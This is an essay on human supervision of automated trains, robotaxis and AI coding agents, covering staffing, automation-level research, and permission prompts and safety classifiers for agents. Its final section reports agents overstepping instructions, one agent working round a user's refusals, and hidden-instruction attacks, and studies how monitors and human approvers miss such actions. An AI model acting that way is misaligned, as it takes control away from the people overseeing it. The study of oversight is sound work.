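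The video also arrives late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. If a person abroad were steering a car at 50 km/h, it would travel about 7 metres in the half second it took for the video to reach them and their command to return. The delay matters far less when the car is stationary and the person only has to answer a question.

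Next, the operator has to diagnose why the machine stopped. A real obstacle, a false detection and a fault each call for a different response, and mistakes can be dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

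All seven companies that the senator questioned said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This safeguard should work when the advice conflicts with what the vehicle can detect, as when an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter. It is weaker when the vehicle sends a question because it cannot determine the answer itself. The school bus case shows that the safeguard can fail, but it is only one case, and companies do not publish how often their assistants are wrong.

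Designers differ in how much control they give the remote worker. In the German train concept, the operator drives the train with a lever. Waymo's assistants offer advice, which the car may reject. The company also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 it had used this only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives its staff no way to drive them and says that a truck will pull over safely by itself if nobody answers its request.

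Finally, the operator hands the task back. On a train, this means confirming that the cause of the problem has gone and that automatic running has resumed. At Waymo, an assistant whose advice the car has accepted returns to the pool and may next help a different car. This is efficient, but it may leave nobody checking whether the advice worked. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so someone who takes longer to study an odd scene could score worse on handling time.

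### Why pure standby is a poor job

If requests are rare, a remote operator may have little to do. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that an operator who only watches and waits for a disruption faces much the same monotony as a GoA2 driver. They suggest giving operators some of the dispatcher's work, and perhaps some remote driving when nothing is wrong.

Naumann and Brandenburger, in *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, describe what such a job might look like. Some tasks, such as planning and watching traffic in the area, would continue all day. Others, such as speaking to passengers or driving on sight, would arise only when a train needed help.

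Extra duties keep people occupied but take time the operator may need when several trains need help at once, so the routine work must be easy to drop or pass to a colleague. Waymo avoids idle standby by having a shared pool of assistants answer brief requests from the whole fleet. However, a pool that is busy on an ordinary day has little spare capacity when many cars need help at once.

Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while Tesla describes shifts with 7.5 hours of active work. Nobody has published a comparison of how well people perform under the two arrangements.

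### More work for Dutch traffic controllers

Automation can also create work for people who were never on the train. Lo and colleagues report a Dutch simulation that is a useful test of this, although it concerned GoA2 trains, which keep their drivers. It covered a busy stretch of railway that includes Schiphol Airport. Twenty-six people took part: 13 traffic controllers, who set routes and manage incidents; six network controllers, who reroute and cancel trains; and seven drivers.

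Each team worked through two situations. In one, several trains were six to ten minutes late. In the other, a police operation and a broken set of points disrupted the service. The teams worked through both first with today's trains and then with every train running under ATO. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

| Average workload | Today's trains | ATO |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers, delays | 2.8 | 3.6 |
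| Network controllers, delays | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Traffic controllers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for the delays but not for the disruption. The main cause of the increase was a mismatch between ATO and the way Dutch controllers work. At present, a traffic controller handles a small delay locally by changing when the route will be set, without changing the timetable. ATO trains follow the planned times, so a network controller had to change the timetable for each delay. The software did not detect conflicts between trains or suggest solutions.

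The ATO sessions always came second and used the same scenarios. Participants said this made them easier, so the order may have hidden part of the increase. But participants had received only brief training in the new procedures, and the simulator had technical faults, both of which may have added to the increase. Because of the faults, the researchers also could not use any data on how well people performed.

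The study shows that a railway can't calculate its staffing from the driver's tasks alone, because automating the train may change who has to solve a delay. It doesn't show that ATO always makes a controller's job harder, since better software and a clearer division of work might remove the extra load.

### How many machines one person can serve

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend helping it before leaving it alone again. Then

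machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one machine runs unaided, the number of others the person can help is its neglect time divided by the interaction time. The "+ 1" counts the first machine.

Suppose each machine needs 2 minutes of help after every 60 minutes of running. The formula gives 60 / 2 + 1 = 31 machines. Each one has a 62-minute cycle, and helping all 31 takes exactly 62 minutes.

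That leaves no time for a break, and it works only if requests for help arrive in perfect rotation. Real requests bunch together. If the gaps between requests and the time needed for help both vary at random around those averages, the average wait is about 8 minutes with 31 machines and about a minute and a half with 15. These figures come from standard queueing theory and assume exponential distributions, a common choice for such problems.

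Waits are much longer when a shared cause makes many machines need help at once. If 30 machines request help at the same moment, the first gets it immediately, the second waits 2 minutes and the last waits 58, for an average wait of 29 minutes. Such an event hardly changes the month's average number of requests per hour, so a manager who looks only at that figure may see no reason to add staff.

Machines in a fleet are prone to such correlated failures because they run the same software, depend on the same phone network and face the same storms. Ordinary vehicles face the storms too, but each has a driver to deal with them.

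The longest acceptable wait is a better basis for staffing than the average workload. If no machine should wait more than 4 minutes and each needs 2 minutes of help, one person can handle three simultaneous calls, starting the first immediately, the second after 2 minutes and the third after 4. Thirty simultaneous calls therefore require ten people, although one person could in theory do all the work on an average day.

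Paying nine people to wait for a rare emergency is expensive, and the waiting would be monotonous. An operator can reduce the number of staff it needs by keeping trained people on call, or by letting one person send the same instruction to a whole group of machines. It can also take machines out of service before the queue gets too long. In its reply to Senator Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

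How long a stopped machine can safely wait for help depends on where it has stopped. A train at a platform with its doors open can wait half an hour without much danger, but a car in the middle of a junction can delay an ambulance within minutes. Designing the machine to stop somewhere harmless may therefore help as much as hiring more people.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

In February 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, but the estimate is crude because not every car is on the road at once and some of the assistants specialise in collisions and other emergencies. Waymo does not disclose the actual ratio.

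Such a ratio is plausible on ordinary days. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If it takes 20 seconds, then by the fan-out formula one assistant can handle 43 cars, as long as each car needs help no more than once every 14 minutes. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't check whether this condition holds.

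On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

This worked well enough for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

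Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could therefore usually handle dark signals, but the company had not prepared for so many confirmation requests from them at once.

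Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and first responders moved at least two of them. The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles, since Waymo counted only 829 cars in the area.

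Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate here. Requesting confirmation as a precaution was reasonable for one car at one broken light. It became a problem when hundreds of cars did the same and Waymo let them keep driving into the area.

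Besides making the requests coincide, the power cut shortened the neglect time, because a car that got past one dark signal soon reached another. Suppose a car met a dark signal every 3 minutes and asked for help each time. With 20-second interactions, one assistant could serve only ten cars, compared with 43 on the ordinary day above. Waymo's cars did not ask at every signal, so this exaggerates the effect, but any increase in requests per car would have reduced the number of cars each assistant could serve.

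Stalled cars can also make the queue harder to clear. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law. An assistant who treats each car separately may tell one to move before the car blocking it has gone. Someone needs to see the whole street and decide the order in which the cars move, much as a railway controller does with trains.

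Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how short of staff it was that evening. The figure of 70 assistants dates from two months later and covers every city where Waymo operates. Some of the 1,593 stops also had ordinary causes such as congestion. Still, the backlog Waymo itself describes is good evidence that its arrangements could not cope with a failure shared by hundreds of cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that are out. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. This is probably better than simply hiring more assistants to answer them. But it only helps with power cuts, and the next failure that affects many cars at once may have another cause.

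One came on 4 July 2026, when crowds left San Francisco's fireworks display. KQED, a local public broadcaster, reports in *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* that dozens of stalled Waymo cars delayed traffic. Waymo said that batteries had run out in the heavy traffic, and several cars had to wait for a tow truck. A remote assistant can't recharge a battery, so this time the shortage may have been of people and equipment on the street. The February ratio may also be out of date, because the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026).

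### Qualifications and Germany's technical supervisor

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants, so each company sets its own. Waymo requires its assistants to have a driving licence, a clean driving record and a certificate for each type of request. They retrain every six months, and any who make a mistake lose certification until they complete further training.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, which Senator Markey's office calls a safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains them in local US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. Without error rates for each centre, it is impossible to say whether location affects safety.

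Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more specific. It requires every driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside the car. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for instance because a lorry is blocking its lane, it stops safely and proposes a way round. The supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the car's technical condition and contact the passengers if the car has brought itself to a safe stop.

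A regulation from 2022 sets out the qualifications. A technical supervisor normally needs

- an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering
- training on the particular system
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows they are reliable.

The owner of the vehicle must also have liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

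An engineering background should help someone interpret a warning about the brakes or sensors. It is less clearly useful for judging whether a police officer is waving the car through, which many experienced drivers could do just as well. Training on the particular system probably matters more, because it can teach supervisors what the car tends to misread.

The law doesn't require supervisors to watch each car continuously, so they can look after several at once. It also sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor. A supervisor could therefore receive 30 requests at the same moment, and being a fully qualified engineer would not shorten the thirtieth passenger's wait.

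## Whether more automation always asks more of the person

The evidence is mixed on whether each added grade of automation makes ordinary work easier and failures harder to handle. The cases so far seem to suggest that it does, and Bainbridge's argument supports this view. Laboratory experiments also support it fairly well, but studies of professionals in realistic simulators mostly don't. One study of train drivers suggests that working with a more automated system can be less tiring.

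### Degree of automation

To test the rule, researchers compare systems by their degree of automation, which combines how much the machine does and at which stage of the work. They usually divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

An obstacle detector on a train could work at any of these stages. It could draw the driver's attention to something on the track, identify it as a person, advise the driver to brake, or apply the brakes. It could also do more or less within a stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list several options, recommend one, or select one unless the driver objects.

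A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or also covers later stages. This definition ranks systems but doesn't measure how much they differ, so nobody can say that a train that brakes itself is twice as automated as one that gives advice. Some pairs can't be ranked, such as a system that analyses everything but never acts and one that analyses little but sometimes acts.

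### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call the rule the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its main support is a 2014 meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the meta-analysis's four authors, later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Most participants were students. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

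| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Participants' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the rule predicts, but only the benefit for routine performance is well established. The workload result was not statistically significant, and the situation awareness result barely was. In individual experiments, situation awareness fell with more automation in five, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

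These correlations show how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how far. A designer can't use them to predict whether a breakdown will delay the operator by one second or one minute.

The losses seemed to begin when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is possibly because people who still choose what to do have to keep thinking about the situation, so they understand it better when the automation fails. If manual recovery matters, this favours leaving people some part in deciding.

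However, only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both of those. The boundary is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than −0.90 suggests.

Automation that only directs attention can also make failures harder to catch. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested people in simulated air traffic control who had two aids, one that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict and one with a higher degree of automation. It concluded that having both could help when only the more automated aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

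### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the rule on licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews worked through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support.

In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open and the software could not continue to the next step. Further disturbances then brought the same system back into use. Ideally, the crew would close a separate valve quickly, before the plant lost too much coolant.

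Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

An earlier presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, described related studies, including another experiment with automated procedures. Most of its participants were engineers, and they worked alone. Automation made their routine work more efficient, as the rule predicts. It had no effect on performance during failures, workload or situation awareness, so the drawback the rule predicts did not appear.

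The presentation also describes how researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. They tried counting how often automatic devices acted, adding up how long the devices ran, and subtracting the operators' manual work. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. This makes the rule hard to apply to a whole plant, where hundreds of devices switch on and off as conditions change, but it doesn't undermine experiments that compare versions of one aid.

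Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also re-examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Most of the correlations were zero. But only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown, and another had just six participants. These experiments therefore provide little evidence for or against the rule among professionals.

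### The objections to the control-room study

Wickens and colleagues argue that the control-room study was not a proper test, mainly because a valve failed rather than the software that helped the crew. More help from working software might well make a broken valve easier to deal with.

This is reasonable, but the distinction is less clear in practice. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected because ice had blocked the speed probes, and the pilots had to take over. The nuclear crews also had to act when their software could go no further. Yet Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper had listed the experiment's performance result under routine work, which shows how hard the result is to classify. The study had no separate measure of routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improved ordinary work while making failures worse.

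The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The result may partly reflect the operators' general knowledge of the plant, so it is weak evidence that automation helped them follow events as they happened.

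The operators' own opinions fitted the rule better. They reported that with more automation, cooperation with the system was poorer and it was harder to stay involved. These ratings deserve some weight, because experienced operators may sense a risk that did not show up in a few test scenarios. But the ratings could also reflect unfamiliarity with the software, and they are not evidence that the crews performed worse.

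Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or task performance. That makes a large loss of performance less likely, though a smaller one could still matter in an emergency. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), while Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex workplaces.

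### Expertise, realism or measurement

Expertise may explain the difference. A student who has practised a task for an hour may know little about it beyond what the automation displays, whereas a licensed operator can draw on years of training, and other crew members may notice what one person misses. If expertise is why automation did no harm, Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators applies here too.

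Expertise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The engineers in the other procedure experiment worked alone and most were not licensed operators, but they showed no losses either.

The tasks also differed. In a typical laboratory experiment, the automation does one well-defined job until it stops working, and the participant has to resume it. In the control room, the crew was already following the plant through many displays and procedures, and only part of the work became harder. An operator who stays involved in the surrounding work may lose less when one aid reaches its limit.

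More automation also does not always reduce workload for novices doing a realistic task. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, students ran procedures in a nuclear simulator. In one condition they approved the system's actions, and in the other it ran by itself except in particular circumstances. Their overall workload was 22 out of 100 with approval and 25 without, not a significant difference. The more automatic version increased their sense of time pressure from 19 to 28, perhaps because the system set the pace. But they responded to a second task in about 10 seconds instead of 12.5, which suggests that they had more attention to spare.

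Research on cars is similarly mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Differences in measurement are the hardest explanation to rule out. The meta-analysis combined direct tests of situation awareness with errors that suggested its absence, while the control-room study used ratings of importance, so the two may have measured different things. A better experiment would give licensed crews and novices the same realistic task, make the same aid fail, and measure both groups in the same way before and after the failure.

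For now, it seems sensible to expect some loss when a machine starts making decisions for someone with little else to keep them involved. There is much less reason to expect every further step in automation to make a professional's job harder.

### Train drivers and remote operators

The rule fits rail grades even less well. In most of these experiments, the person keeps the same job while the machine does more of it, but moving from GoA2 to remote operation takes the person out of the cab and gives them a different job.

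*Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019) compared these jobs in a simulator. Thirty-two professional train drivers took part, each at only one grade. Those at the high grade worked as remote operators and drove trains by hand when the system requested help.

Participants rated their workload, as well as their sleepiness before and after two hours of simulated work. Fatigue rose over time and was significantly higher at the intermediate grade than in remote operation, but workload was significantly higher in remote operation.

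People can do more work and feel less tired, because having too little to do can be tiring. The extra work may even have been an improvement, since drivers with ATO felt underloaded in the group's earlier workload study. A remote operator who has to diagnose a problem and drive a train past it has a reason to stay engaged.

The result depends heavily on the job the researchers designed. Their remote operators had active tasks, but operators in a real control room might have far fewer, or too many at once.

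Two hours is also much shorter than a normal shift, so the study can't show whether remote operators would stay less tired through a whole night. Novelty may have kept them alert, as in the group's earlier studies. Participants rated their own fatigue, so the result doesn't show who would have missed a signal. Different people worked at each grade, so differences between them may have affected the comparison, especially with only 32 participants.

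The study also doesn't show that GoA2 is more tiring than manual driving. The same group's earlier fatigue experiment found no such difference over two hours. Fatigue might therefore stay the same from manual driving to GoA2 and fall only when the person moves to a more active job in the control room.

In his paper for the European Union Agency for Railways, Brandenburger argues that work at GoA3 and GoA4 can be better than work at GoA2 for workload, fatigue and some aspects of performance. His graph of all three across the grades is schematic, and some of its lines show predictions instead of observations. The paper cites his own research, so it is not independent support for the 32-driver study.

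The comparison shows that strain need not rise with every grade. The demand for vigilance can peak in the middle, at GoA2. At a higher grade, the machine can take over the watching and leave the person to solve problems. Whether this makes the job better depends on how often those problems arise, how many trains the operator looks after, and what the operator does in between.

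## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An AI coding agent writes and changes software. When a developer asks it to repair a login page, for example, it reads and edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Many coding agents can ask for permission before each consequential step, which makes the user an approver. Unlike the driver of a GoA2 train, an approver doesn't have to notice anything unprompted, because the agent shows what it is about to do and waits for an answer.

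Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, users have to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. This can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). "Every 10 seconds I have to click something," one developer complained in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners.

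### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

A typical permission prompt shows a command or a short description of the action. To judge an action, the practitioners in that study wanted to know how much it could affect, whether it fitted the task they had set, and whether they could undo it. They often can't work this out from the command alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

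Sometimes even a complete description of an action isn't enough to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copied raw invoice data into a file several steps earlier and now asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the instruction.

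To find out what a prompt should show, the researchers split 80 volunteers evenly among four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
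| The same facts, linked to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, not just more suspicious. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the linked facts. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from linking them could be due to chance.

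Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as they did with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a developer's day. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may stop reading carefully when unsafe requests are rare, as they are in ordinary work.

### How developers answer prompts

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse.

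Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant. The two checks cover different risks, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

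Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make developers careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make them more careful.

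Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reported 93%. These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 deserved refusal.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users may have few good alternatives. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control.

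### How the automatic reviewer works

Claude Code has an automatic reviewer called auto mode. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review, since developers can inspect and reverse the edits later. For most other actions, a second AI model, called the classifier, approves or blocks each one.

As Anthropic describes the original version, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue it into approving something. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier examines the action again, reasoning step by step. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

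Adding the second check leads to far fewer interruptions but reduces safety somewhat. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be from about 9% to 30%.

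In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Users should be better at judging their own consent, because they know what they meant.

When the classifier blocks an action needlessly, the agent usually has to retry only once. This is a reason to let the classifier stop actions without human approval, just as automatic train protection can brake a train without the driver's approval.

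### The planted dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment comparing this classifier with human approvers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

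The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

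The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were evidently hard for both.

Blocking every command that either one flagged would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, instead of 89.0%. An approver who reads prompts the way these testers did would therefore add almost nothing as a backup.

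Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the testers' two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable.

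### How far to trust the result

The testers had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and some may have guessed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any harm. A developer working on their own company's customer database would probably take more care. But people who know they are being evaluated might concentrate harder than usual.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. A tester who refused every request would have caught every dangerous command but been useless as an approver. The 0.4% figure suggests that the classifier does not simply refuse everything, though it comes from an earlier version and different actions.

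In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of approving actions and that auto mode is the better solution. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

Anthropic's data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

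Human approvers did much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In the invoice researchers' experiment, the volunteers who saw only a short description blocked 45% of unsafe requests.

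Half the requests in one experiment and more than a third in the other were unsafe or excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one per session. People may read more carefully when they keep finding problems. Yan's prompts also described everyday actions in plain language, which is easier to judge than a line of code. The 13.6% is therefore best understood as the result for rare, technical requests in the middle of other work, conditions that are common when coding with an agent.

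Setting rules in advance did not help Yan's participants. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, but still blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when the assistant asked.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

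Part of the difference comes from what the buttons mean. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user says what to change. Many plan rejections are therefore probably requests for a revision. Most individual commands are harmless, so 3% might not be far below the share that should be refused.

A plan is also easier to judge than a permission prompt. It describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and the user sees it before the agent starts, while they are still thinking about the task. A permission prompt interrupts whatever they have moved on to, and they may need to reconstruct several earlier steps to understand it.

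Refusing a command can also achieve less than the user expects. After one developer in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to its reading that file, or to its using the password at all.

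Approving a plan applies human judgement to the aim and the general approach, where it seems most useful. It can't replace checking actions, though, because a sensible plan may still lead to a dangerous command.

### When the classifier hands back control

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is a sensible limit on an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but it leaves the user with the harder cases. The easy approvals have already gone through, and the agent has often responded to the easy refusals by finding a safer method. The remaining cases include actions that look dangerous but may be necessary, and actions whose approval depends on what the user meant by an earlier instruction.

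The person can answer that last question better than the classifier if they know what the agent has been doing. After an hour of other work they may not know, which is the problem Bainbridge described of an operator having to decide without an up-to-date picture of the plant. The person also never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly allowed.

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In one group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Although excessive actions made up most of what they reviewed, these participants approved 46% of them, compared with 40% among people who reviewed all 18 actions. Screening out harmless requests saved participants effort but didn't make them noticeably better at refusing excessive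 ones.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with its experiment if developers set aside time to review a few important actions with the relevant history in front of them. That is different from clicking through a hundred prompts while doing something else, though both count as manual approval.

### Reviewing the code afterwards

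Approvers also check finished work. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, an agent can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. A human reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, made over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. They divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal stages. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

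From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving. Even at the end, fewer than half of reviews resulted in approval, far below the 97% seen with permission prompts.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, with reviewers inspecting the agents' code less as they got used to it. Alternatively, the agents may have improved. Their developers updated them during those months, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments.

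The researchers offer several arguments against this, some stronger than others. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But this could also happen if only the agents' code had improved. The proposed changes did not get smaller, though a change can improve without shrinking.

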